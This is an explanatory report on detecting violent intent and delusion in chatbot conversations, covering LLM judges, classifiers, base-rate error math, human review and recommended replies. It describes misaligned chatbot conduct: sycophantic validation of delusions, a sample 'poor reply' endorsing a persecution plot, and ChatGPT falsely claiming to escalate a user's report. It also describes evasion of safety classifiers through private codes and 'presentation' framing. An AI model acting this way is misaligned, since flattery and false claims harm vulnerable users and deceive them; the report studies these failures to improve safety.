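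### How accurate are the labels?

Moore and colleagues reviewed every message their judge flagged and confirmed 62% of the flags for violent intent and 85% of those for suicidal thoughts. They reviewed only a small sample of the other messages, so these figures do not show how many violent messages the judge missed.

They also compared the judge with people on 560 messages, 20 for each of the 28 codes, and the two agreed 77.9% of the time. They chose half of the messages because the judge had flagged them and drew the other half at random, which is closer to what a monitoring system would face. In the 280 random messages, people found 25 instances of the codes. The judge caught 19 of them but also flagged 30 messages that people rejected, so only 39% of its flags were correct.

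Part of the difficulty is that people also disagree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, three human raters scored 0.61 with each other, and the judge scored 0.57 against their majority view. A better judge alone could not fix this, because the researchers would still have to decide what counts.

The rubric for violent intent also differs from what a threat assessor would want. It counts a parent's plan to spank a child. It leaves out intentions the user describes in the past tense, so "I nearly went after him last week" might not count, although an assessor would certainly ask about it. Moore and colleagues say their inventory cannot separate delusional conversations from others. They recommend using the judge only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

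A smaller classifier can look more accurate. Shimgekar and colleagues trained one on Reddit posts to estimate the probability that a text contains delusion-related language. On posts it had not seen, 94% of its flags were correct, and it found 88% of the delusion-related posts. However, a post's label depended mainly on which forum it came from, and many of the posts labeled as unrelated to delusions came from forums about cooking, engineering or home repairs. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize the subject of a post. It could flag someone who calmly describes a past episode of paranoia and miss someone who politely explains a delusional belief about his manager.

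The score may still be useful if it is updated throughout a conversation. When the researchers gave the chatbot the current score before each reply, delusion-related language rose much less in their simulated conversations.

### Can a language model do a threat assessor's coding?

Assessors judge fixation and last-resort behavior from a whole case, so labels on single messages may not capture them. Acklin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could code all 18 items of the TRAP-18 from a written summary of one case, a man with severe paranoid psychosis and personal grievances but no political ideology.

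GPT-4o's own description of the instrument contained errors, so the researchers first gave it a 2,430-word teaching guide. They then gave it the 2,850-word anonymized summary and asked it to mark each item present, absent or unknown and justify each answer. Two trained people independently coded the same summary in 3 hours and 2.5 hours, while GPT-4o took less than two minutes.

GPT-4o and both human coders found fixation, leakage and a direct threat, and none of the other five warning behaviors. But when the researchers repeated the task five times with the same material, only two runs matched the human coding on all eight behaviors. One run missed fixation, one added identification and one added last-resort behavior. Agreement among the runs was 0.69 on the chance-corrected scale. The perfect agreement in the main comparison therefore depended partly on which run the researchers used.

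The researchers had tried to prevent such variation by asking for a "temperature" of 0, a setting that makes a model's output less random. They made the request in their written instructions, which probably did not change the setting.

The ten longer-term characteristics were harder for both the two people and GPT-4o to judge. The two people disagreed on two of them, giving an agreement score of 0.58. In the first comparison, GPT-4o's agreement score was 0.62 with one person and 0.23 with the other.

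One case cannot establish how accurate the model is, and this case was easier than a chat log because someone had already gathered the relevant facts from real records and written them up. A monitoring system would have to find the same facts among thousands of messages about other things, and many of those facts would not appear in the messages. The study also had no independent standard, because its lead author's ratings served as the correct answers. Meloy, who owns the TRAP-18, was another author.

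The procedure the study recommends would suit the detector's fourth step. A human evaluator codes the case first, then compares the result with the model's coding and runs the model several times to see which answers change. Coding first makes the evaluator less likely to adopt the model's view.

### Reading the model's probabilities

All of these methods judge finished text. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, instead measure what a chatbot was likely to write. Their method, GAUGE, uses the probabilities a language model computes for possible next words, including words it does not choose.

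GAUGE has a list of emotion words. At each point in a reply, it records the logarithm of each word's probability, and it averages these values over the whole reply to get a list of numbers, z. Beforehand, the researchers use dialogues that people have labeled safe or harmful to calibrate a second list, λ. A harmful example moves λ toward that example's numbers and a safe one moves it away. The main risk score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

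risk = cos(λ, z)

GAUGE's first score approaches 1 when the pattern in the new reply closely resembles the harmful pattern. A second score measures how strong the risky emotions are. Because the model computes its probabilities anyway, GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time. But the operator needs access to those probabilities, so the method suits a developer better than an outside auditor.

GAUGE reached an AUROC of 0.67 on a test set of dialogues in which the harm depends on context. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.59, and a hate speech detector scored 0.51. Even GAUGE's score is too low for a system that acts without human review.

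A second test counted only how many unsafe requests got through. Of 299 requests that are unsafe for children, GAUGE let through 6% and Llama Guard 3 let through 97%. This looks far more impressive than the first result, but a system that blocked everything would score 0%, so the result needs a matching figure for how many harmless requests each system blocks.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE has trouble telling harmful reinforcement from empathy. "I understand why you feel hopeless" may score as risky because of its negative emotion words. Missing a harmful reply is the more important error for delusions, since a chatbot that helps build a delusional narrative is often cheerful. A reply that congratulates a man on decoding his neighbor's signals contains little distress, so GAUGE could miss it. The method also scores one reply at a time, so it would need a running total to detect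 escalation.

### Forecasting the next escalation

A detector would be more useful if it could warn of a dangerous turn before it happened. Real conversations between abusers and victims are too private to share widely, so *ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,171 artificial ones about violence against women and girls, based on crime statistics, legal definitions and British reviews of domestic homicides. The conversations form 200 scenarios, and each has an escalation level from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe threats or violence).

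The forecasting task was to predict the level of the next conversation in a scenario from all the earlier ones. Always predicting that the level would stay the same was right 70% of the time, but this rule can never predict a rise. The best trained model was right 67% of the time and could predict some rises. Its F1 score for rises was 0.548, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted rises that are correct with the share of real rises that the model finds.

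The trained model also warned of only one third of the first severe events, with no false alerts. The test included just 30 scenarios, so the absence of false alerts is based on few cases.

Models given only instructions did much worse. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were right less than 19% of the time, because they predicted the highest level for about 80% of the examples. A company that asked a chatbot "Is this about to turn violent?" could get many false alarms.

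These results may not carry over to chatbots. The conversations are between an abuser and a victim, and someone who threatens a partner writes differently from someone who confides in a machine. A language model also wrote the conversations to fit the escalation levels, which may make the levels easier to detect. On real Wikipedia and Reddit discussions, the trained models predicted personal attacks better than chance, but only weakly, with a best AUROC of 0.643.

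The scenarios often include a calm or remorseful period after a severe event, a pattern taken from research on abusive relationships. A running total that decays quickly would fall during that period, and the system would treat the case as over. One solution is to store the highest total the user has reached as well as the current one.

### What memory across conversations and accounts adds

A detector that starts over with each new chat would miss much of this. The harmed users' logs contain some very long conversations, but the median conversation had 14 messages, and one person had 984 conversations. If the man in the example had opened a new chat for each exchange, a total that reset every time would never have risen above 11. The judge would also have had no earlier messages to show why he was asking about opening hours.

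To solve this, a system can store the total, or a summary of the evidence, with the account. In May 2026, OpenAI reported tests of "safety summaries", which give a model safety-related context from earlier in a conversation or from other conversations. With them, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases about harm to others and by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. These figures measure the model's replies, but the same context could also help a judge or a human reviewer.

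OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a stored summary can affect every later conversation. If a summary mistook a novelist's plot for a real plan to kill a former manager, the chatbot could treat the novelist as a threat for months. Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems can also lose the assistant's corrections. A safety summary would therefore need to record who said what and whether it was fiction.

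Storing evidence by account also lets a company respond to a pattern across chats. OpenAI's plan to pause accounts after several violent chats is a simple version of this. It counts chats instead of keeping a decaying total, and has the advantage that users can understand it.

Still, an account doesn't always correspond to one person. Family members may share one, which mixes their histories. Someone can also open a second account or move to another company's chatbot, where the total starts from zero. A company could link accounts through a phone number or payment card, but it would then keep a longer record of sensitive conversations, including those of many people who were never dangerous. Linking records between companies would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

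## How often would a detector be wrong?

A detector that checks every account will mostly check people who are not dangerous. Even if it rarely flags one of them by mistake, its false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. The size of the problem depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among all the accounts checked.

### One dangerous user in a million

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one user in a million, or 800 people, is preparing an attack, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 720 attackers, misses 80, and flags about 800,000 people who are planning nothing. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 0.09%, or about 1,100 false alarms for each attacker it finds.

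The general formula is Bayes' rule:

precision = (s × π) / (s × π + q × (1 − π))

Here π is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous users the detector catches, and q is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. The ratio s/q, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous. In the example it is 0.9/0.001 = 900. The odds started at about one to a million, so a flag raises them to only about 900 to a million.

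Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the rule to show how strong a detector has to be to reach a chosen precision, α:

s/q ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

If one user in a million is dangerous, a detector must be about a million times more likely to flag a dangerous user than a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of about a million) for half of its flags to be correct. If it caught 90% of dangerous users, it could wrongly flag no more than nine in every ten million harmless users.

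Pollanen writes about the software that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. At a base rate of 3%, such a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right about half the people it flags. Current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6, according to published evidence. The same limit applies to human judgment. Leakage in Almond and colleagues' survey has a ratio of about 4 (61% against 14%). Taken alone, it would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about four in a million.

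A good test result can mislead for the same reason. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports 94% precision for detecting violence toward others, with eight false alarms and one missed case. But more than a tenth of the test examples were ones the filter should flag. If only one in a million were, and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

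### Adding a second review

Companies do not have to act on the first flag. At OpenAI, the staff review and the deeper investigation come before any action. Suppose each of these two stages passes 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. The table continues the invented example with these rates.

| Stage | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision | Share of all dangerous users still flagged |
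|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 720 | 800,000 | 0.09% | 90% |
| Staff review | 648 | 8,000 | 7.5% | 81% |
| Deeper investigation | 583 | 80 | 88% | 73% |

Review greatly improves precision, but every stage loses some real cases. The table's figures are optimistic because they treat each stage's mistakes as independent. Reviewers read the same chat as the detector, so a realistic fictional murder plot that fools the software may also fool them. A later stage helps most when it uses new information, such as the user's earlier conversations.

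Staff time also limits how many flags a company can review. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 800,000 flags would take more than 130,000 hours. If that many arrived every week, a company would need over 3,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A company with a small team would have to raise the detector's threshold and accept more missed cases.

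Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has published figures from a real two-stage system for detecting suicide and self-harm. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing an LLM judge's labels. The clinicians found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six and five of the other 594, so its precision was 55%. That is a good result for a first screen, but the base rate was 1%, about 10,000 times the rate in the invented example.

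In a separate batch of 10,000 conversations, the judge flagged 276 that Ash's regular classifier had missed, but clinicians confirmed a risk in only 45 of them. Across the whole audit, two clinicians agreed on 97% of the cases they reviewed. Agreement might be lower for violence, where a reviewer has to judge both what someone feels and what they will do to another person.

### How common are signs of delusion?

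Signs of delusion are far more common than preparation for an attack, so a detector for them can be much more precise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show each of three kinds of sign in a given week. The last column applies the invented detector's 90% and 0.1% rates to those estimates.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Precision of the invented detector |
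|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 57% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 57% |

The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The categories overlap, so the rates can't be added to get a total. The Decoder converts each of the 0.15% rates to about 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates were unchanged, at least 630,000 of those users would have possible psychosis or mania, and at least 1.35 million would be in each of the other groups.

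These estimates also have a base-rate problem, because OpenAI has to detect the signs to count them. If its method wrongly flagged 0.05% of healthy users, most of the 0.07% could be false alarms. If it missed many real cases, the true rate could be higher. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

The rates also do not measure how often ChatGPT co-built a delusion. Someone with psychosis may only have asked for a recipe, and someone absorbed in a false theory of physics may show no sign of psychosis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study, comes closer to the question. It used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but in some of these the chatbot validated elaborate stories of persecution. About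 one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These are shares of conversations, so they cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's shares of users.

### Cases that look dangerous

Many of the 0.1% of harmless users in the example would be people who write about violence or extraordinary beliefs for ordinary reasons.

**Fiction and role-play.** A crime novelist may spend months writing about a killer, so a violent plot is weak evidence. It matters more whether the victim is a real person, whether the user wants details that the scene does not need, and whether they discuss the story as fiction, including its drafts and point of view. In role-play with a chatbot companion, a reviewer would also look for signs that the user is acting on the plot, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did when he drove to the airport.

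Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted, intrusive thoughts of hurting someone they love. The thoughts horrify them, and clinicians do not take them as a sign that the person will act. But a detector could score someone high on both leakage and fixation if they describe the same violent image every night and keep asking whether it makes them a monster. Fear of the thought, attempts to resist it and avoidance of anything that triggers it would suggest an obsession, while a grievance against the person they imagine hurting, approval of the violence or preparation for it would suggest danger.

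A user who writes that God answered a prayer is expressing a belief that a large community shares, so the belief alone is not a delusion. A reviewer would ask whether others in the user's tradition would recognize the experience, and whether the user is still sleeping, working and seeing people. A command to hurt someone, or a revelation that came from the chatbot, would be more worrying. A shared belief can still be unsafe, because groups also share extreme overvalued beliefs.

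People angry about politics have long said that politicians deserve to hang. Most of them only want a different government, and a detector that treated such remarks as threats would discourage legitimate speech. It could distinguish a developing threat from rhetoric by looking for interest in one official's movements, a personal loss that the user blames on that official, and a conviction that only violence is left.

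Someone who claims to have solved a famous problem may be right or may have made an honest mistake, and neither is a delusion. The best further evidence is an independent check by an expert, an experiment or a second chatbot that has not seen the earlier praise, followed by how the user reacts if the result is negative. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to Fortune (2025), he gave up the belief after about three weeks with help from Google's Gemini. His case shows why a grandiose claim should be checked before anyone makes a diagnosis, because an outside answer helped change his mind.

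Jokes also cause false alarms, and reviewers may be unable to tell from the text whether a user is joking. In August 2026 a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the man later said he had been joking, and that he had not been arrested or charged as of 4 September. The absence of a charge does not prove that he was joking, so a case can be hard to label correctly even after a referral.

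### The stoplight model

Interest in mass killers is an especially difficult case, because identification with earlier attackers is a warning behavior. Online, fans of mass killers form a loose network called the True Crime Community, which is separate from the much larger audience for crime podcasts and documentaries. Herberhold (2026), in *The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'*, sorts its members into three groups, based on more than three years of undercover research:

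- Romanticizers are attracted to a killer or see themselves as fans. Their profiles often say "I do not condone", and they do not want to commit violence.
- Idolizers admire a killer and copy the person's appearance or way of writing. Some may want to carry out an attack, but they lack the capability.
- Identifiers feel inspired by an attack, believe they could carry one out and begin to move along the pathway to violence.

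*Understanding TCC and online radicalization to violence* describes identifiers as the smallest but most dangerous group. Herberhold stresses that neither attraction to a killer nor identification with the community shows intent by itself. An assessor needs a cluster of warning behaviors. Many members are more likely to harm themselves than others, so a flag may be a reason to offer support even when there is no threat to others.

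The model is more useful to a chatbot company as a guide to further questions than as a classifier. Anyone can write "I do not condone" in a profile, and a chat may not reveal whether an idolizer has the means to attack. People can also move between groups. Herberhold places the Tumbler Ridge shooter among the identifiers, but only after the attack, when the outcome and much more of the shooter's history were known. A fair test would have assessors sort members without knowing what they later did.

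### Cases a detector would miss

A user can avoid detection without technical skill. One Ash user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. A detector with access to the earlier explanation might have decoded them, but someone hiding a plan would have no reason to explain the code.

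A flimsy excuse can also change how a chatbot responds. Stamatis and colleagues sent several models dangerous requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, then repeated them with the words "This is for a presentation." GPT-5.1's rate of harmful answers about eating disorders rose from 58% to 83%, but GPT-5.2's rate for self-harm fell from 29% to 23%. A fictional frame can work in the same way. If a detector excludes anything presented as a story to avoid flagging novelists, it will also miss people who only pretend to be writing fiction.

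A detector may miss planning that happens in chats it cannot scan. A threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often work around an account ban and keep going. The magazine also identifies the paid accounts that companies buy for their staff as a possible blind spot. More than 9 million people used ChatGPT on such plans as of April 2026, and the terms largely keep their chats private from OpenAI, although the company reserves the right to monitor them for safety. One assessor said most of half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible workplace violence, though those people may not have been using work accounts.

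Missed cases are also hard to count. In the 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, every user who needed crisis information received it. With no failures in 600, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/600, or 0.5%. That limit is too high to be useful for a danger that affects one person in a million, because 0.5% of a million people is 5,000. No practical random sample would contain enough future attackers to show whether a detector catches 90% of them.

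User complaints will not make up for the cases a detector misses. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's view of reality received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so the people a detector misses may be happy with what the chatbot is telling them.

### Unequal errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Pollanen shows this with a simple model of a tool that counts risk markers, such as previous arrests. If police watch one neighborhood more closely, its harmless residents end up with more markers, and the tool wrongly flags more of them.

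Language could have the same effect on a chat detector. In an invented example, a detector flags anyone who shows at least five of ten signals. Each signal appears by chance in 10% of harmless users in one group and 15% in another, perhaps because the second group's everyday idioms sound more violent in translation. If the signals are independent, the detector wrongly flags 0.16% of the first group and 0.99% of the second, so false alarms are about six times as common in the second group even though each signal is only 1.5 times as common.

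The gap would be smaller if dangerous members of the second group also showed more signals, because the detector would then catch more of them. But a judge that reads a language poorly may both take harmless idioms literally and miss real threats in slang. Hearing a dead relative's voice is ordinary in some religious and cultural communities, and a judge unfamiliar with them could mistake mourning for psychosis.

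OpenAI says its network of nearly 300 clinicians has practiced in 60 countries. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI also promised to build local context into how its models calm dangerous conversations. Such advice can improve the rules, but to find out whether error rates are equal across languages, a company would need to have native speakers label random conversations in each language and compare the results.

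### How many false alarms are acceptable?

The answer depends on what happens after a flag. Let B be the average benefit of an action when the user is dangerous, and C the average harm when the user is not. If p is the precision, the action does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Equivalently, the number of false alarms per real case must be less than B/C. In the invented example, the detector alone raises about 1,100 false alarms per real case, so acting on its flags makes sense only if the benefit of acting on a real case is more than 1,100 times the harm of acting on a false alarm.

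A gentler reply could meet that standard. If a chatbot answers a novelist a little more carefully than necessary, the novelist loses very little. But the benefit may also be small, because a careful reply will not stop everyone who is planning an attack. If the chatbot lectures people or treats them as suspects, the harm adds up quickly across 800,000 users. A gentler reply is easier to justify for delusions, because the detector's flags are right much more often and the user may benefit directly when the chatbot stops adding to the story.

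Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes some measures of this milder kind. When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will also limit detailed accounts of past mass attacks for everyone. A universal limit needs no detector, so it doesn't wrongly single anyone out, but it also restricts historians and people who work to prevent attacks.

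Sending a case to a human reviewer has moderate drawbacks. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents an automated judge for mental health conversations, argues that a crisis detector should err toward flagging because "a false positive costs a human a second look". That is reasonable for a few hundred cases, but with 800,000, the extra reviews can delay the urgent ones. Each extra review also means that a stranger reads a private conversation.

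A police visit needs much stronger evidence. After the staff review in the example, there would be about 12 harmless people for every dangerous one. Police visits would frighten some of those harmless people and could hurt others, and a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder might take the visit as proof of their worst fear. After the deeper investigation, there would be about one harmless person for every seven dangerous ones, and visits would be easier to defend when someone could be killed. But that ratio depends entirely on the reviewers' accuracy, which is invented for the example.

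The public cannot yet calculate how often a detector is wrong in practice. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but did not say how many led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). One of the two cases the company cited was that of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He denies guilt and spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. Even complete arrest figures would be an imperfect measure of error, because police can arrest an innocent person, and a dangerous person may give up a plan after talking to the police and never be charged.

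## What should the chatbot say and do?

When a detector raises a flag, the mildest thing a system can do is answer more carefully, but the content of the reply matters. Much of the advice on what a chatbot should write comes from the work of psychiatrists and therapists, who faced the same problem long before chatbots existed.

### How clinicians respond to a delusion

Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. They cite a 2016 paper in which Kyle Arnold and Julia Vakhrusheva urge therapists to resist the "negation reflex", the impulse to contradict. One reason is that contradiction can provoke reactance, the urge to defend a position because someone is pushing against it. A denial can also become part of the delusion. For example, a man who believes that his colleagues are hiding a plot may decide that anyone who denies the plot is in on it.

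Clinicians try to acknowledge that the experience is real and distressing for the person without agreeing with the belief, and to turn the conversation toward coping, safety and professional help. Aquilina and colleagues call this non-collusive empathy. They cite a 2014 study in which acute-care psychiatrists asked patients what they believed and how it affected them. The psychiatrists questioned the belief itself only cautiously, because a patient who feels attacked may stop cooperating.

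In cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis, the therapist and patient use this questioning to investigate the belief together. The therapist treats the belief as one possible explanation and helps the patient look for others. With the man who sees a code in his neighbor's porch light, a therapist might ask what he noticed first, how sure he is, what else could make the light flicker and how the two of them could check. The therapist also helps him get back to sleeping, working and seeing people, which can improve his life even if he never fully gives up the belief.

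A chatbot can copy a therapist's questions more easily than the setting of therapy. A therapist sees the patient for months, notices when he looks worse and can call a colleague. A chatbot has only the text, and it may have spent the previous week agreeing with the user.

### Calming a violent grievance

Threat managers, who handle a case after an assessment, follow a similar principle with violent grievances. They listen to the complaint without accepting that it justifies violence. They also avoid humiliating the person, since humiliation is often part of the grievance, and try to slow any move toward violence. Someone who feels violence is the only option left needs another one, such as a lawyer, a formal complaint, help with money or a relative who will stay the night.

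A chatbot can take a user's loss seriously, ask directly whether they are thinking of hurting someone, refuse to help with a plan, and suggest one practical step they can take today. It shouldn't treat a calmer tone as proof of success, because attackers often grow calmer as their plans become firm.

Deng and colleagues found that chatbots have trouble combining empathy with limits. When simulated users tried to justify harmful behavior, some replies moralized rigidly, while others were so sympathetic that the limits became vague. Moralizing may add to a user's humiliation, and a user may take sympathy without clear limits as permission.

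### Three replies to one message

Suppose the man who blames his former manager writes, "My sister says they cut the whole team. Of course they'd tell her that. I haven't slept since Sunday, and nobody will make him answer for this except me." Earlier, the chatbot had suggested that the manager had spent months planning to fire him.

A poor reply would be, "You've seen through it. They went to your sister because you trust her. You've been more patient than anyone could ask, and he's the one who should be losing sleep." This reply endorses the plot, adds a new detail about the sister, and justifies his anger. It also gives him a reason to distrust the one person offering another explanation.

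A blunt reply would be, "That is false. Nobody plotted against you. You are showing signs of paranoia and need professional help. I can't continue this conversation." The chatbot cannot know what happened at his workplace or diagnose him. It also reverses its earlier claim without explanation, so he may conclude that someone has tampered with it. Finally, it ends the conversation just after he has hinted at violence.

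A better reply might be:

> "Losing that job hurt you, and going without sleep since Sunday makes it harder to bear. I said earlier that he had planned it, but I had no evidence for that and was wrong to say it. Your sister's explanation is simpler, though I can't check it from here. When you say 'except me', are you thinking about hurting him? If you might act on that, please call emergency services now. If not, could you ask your sister to come over tonight? An employment lawyer can look at the dismissal once you've slept."

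This reply responds to his distress and expresses doubt about the plot without claiming certainty. The chatbot takes back what it contributed to the story, so he doesn't have to defend it. It asks about violence plainly and encourages him to turn to his sister rather than pull away from her. Suggesting a lawyer gives him a legal way to pursue his grievance.

The chatbot should also not promise anything it cannot do. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, the Canadian who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT. When Brooks realized the breakthrough wasn't real, he wanted to report what had happened to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside the company. This could have damaged his trust just as he was recovering.

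Experts don't fully agree on the best wording. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A sample reply that OpenAI published in October 2025 is more direct than the clinical advice above. It tells a frightened user, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts," before offering breathing exercises and suggesting people to talk to.

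### Recovering from a conversation that has gone wrong

Writing a good first reply is easier than changing course after weeks of agreement. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, using a long conversation between GPT-5 and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They gave five models either no history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns, followed by a new message from Lee. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

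With the full history, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer with more history. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 with 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with all 116 turns. Both models treated Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell.

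One mistake in the weaker replies can look like good care. Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilizers, but argued that they would protect his ability to catalog glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues call this harm reduction within the frame. The advice is right, but the reason Gemini gave depends on the delusion. If Lee decides that the chatbot has misunderstood the simulation, he loses that reason to take his medication.

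GPT-5.2 instead apologized for having gone along with earlier metaphors. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family that the simulation was real, it declined and drafted one saying that he was frightened and needed support. GPT-5.2 also made mistakes. With no conversation history, it offered Lee perceptual tests as evidence against the simulation, but a committed believer could read almost any result as confirmation. The chatbot and user can investigate a belief together only if they first agree on a test that could count against it.

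The study used one fictional user and, in nearly every case, a single reply for each combination of model, history and message. No real user read the apologies, so the study cannot show whether they soften the sense of betrayal.

A December 2025 test by Anthropic is less encouraging. The company had newer Claude models continue real conversations from older ones. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. When the older model may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

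Opus 4.5 may have done so much better with Lee because his history contained obvious signs of illness, while ordinary flattery gives a model less reason to change how it responds. If so, a model could respond well to a crisis and still fail to notice the weeks of agreement that led to it.

### Adding a check before each reply

A system can also change what the model reads or does before it replies. Aquilina and colleagues tested seven such changes in their simulated conversations. They used only the four models with downloadable weights, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 already scored close to the maximum. With most of these changes, the model first wrote an assessment, a recommendation or a summary, which the researchers' software then added to its instructions for the reply.

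The table shows how six of the changes affected the odds that the model would direct the user to help. An odds ratio above 1 means the model did so more often with the change than without it.

| Change | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Assess delusion, then recommend how to reply | 1.91 | 0.002 |
| Assess distress | 1.88 | 0.002 |
| Assess distress, then recommend how to reply | 1.71 | 0.010 |
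| Add permanent safety instructions | 1.71 | 0.009 |
| Recommend how to reply, with no assessment | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Summarize the conversation | 0.61 | 0.022 |

If a model directed users to help in 20% of its replies, an odds ratio of 1.91 would raise that to 32%, and one of 0.61 would lower it to 13%.

Directing a user to help is only part of a good reply. Assessing distress also cut the odds of enabling harm to 0.36 times the baseline when the user had no delusion, but it had almost no benefit when the user did have one (0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97 times the baseline). Only the combination of a delusion assessment and a recommendation reliably reduced the models' confirmation of delusions. Its odds ratio for a worse score in delusional conversations was 0.40 times that in the matched ones (p = 0.011).

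In these assessments, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the turns that contained a delusion, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that contained only distress. A separate, more capable model could do the checking, and it would also have no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. The users were simulated and reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged and the odds ratios partly reflect differences in the users' messages.

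One plausible reason the summaries failed is that the model restates the delusion just before it replies. The safety summaries in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) are narrower. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious risk. In long single conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases about suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% in cases about harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. Still, the failed summaries and OpenAI's gains together suggest that a summary should record the danger without repeating the user's narrative.

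### Clearing the history or changing the model

A chatbot's earlier endorsements of a user's narrative tend to make it endorse the narrative again. Clearing the context removes those endorsements, which would probably help with a model like GPT-4o.

Removing the conversation history could make things worse with a model like GPT-5.2. Without the history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as philosophy or metaphor because it had no sign that he was ill. It might be better to remove the chatbot's endorsements but keep the signs of danger in the user's messages, along with a note of who said what. None of these studies tested that. When Weilnhammer and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by replacing one concerning reply, the later replies improved only slightly.

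Limiting memory involves the same trade-off. A new chat without stored notes is less likely to revive an "awakened" character, but the model can't see warning signs from earlier chats.

Another option is to move the conversation to a different model. OpenAI reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models, and the experiment with Lee suggests that a good model can recover from another model's bad replies. But some of the harmed users had a coded greeting to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. Such a user might experience a sudden change of voice as a death, or as proof that the company is interfering. The system should at least tell the user about the change.

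### Refusing a role, suggesting a break or ending the chat

A developer could forbid a chatbot to claim feelings or return a user's love. Such a rule is harder to apply to claims about consciousness. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked, with no earlier conversation, whether it returned Lee's feelings, it would not give a confident yes or no. Nicholls and colleagues connect this to Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which permits uncertainty about consciousness. They argue that a vulnerable user may need a clearer answer. A chatbot could leave the philosophical question open and still say clearly that it has no secret mission for the user and is not sending signals outside the chat.

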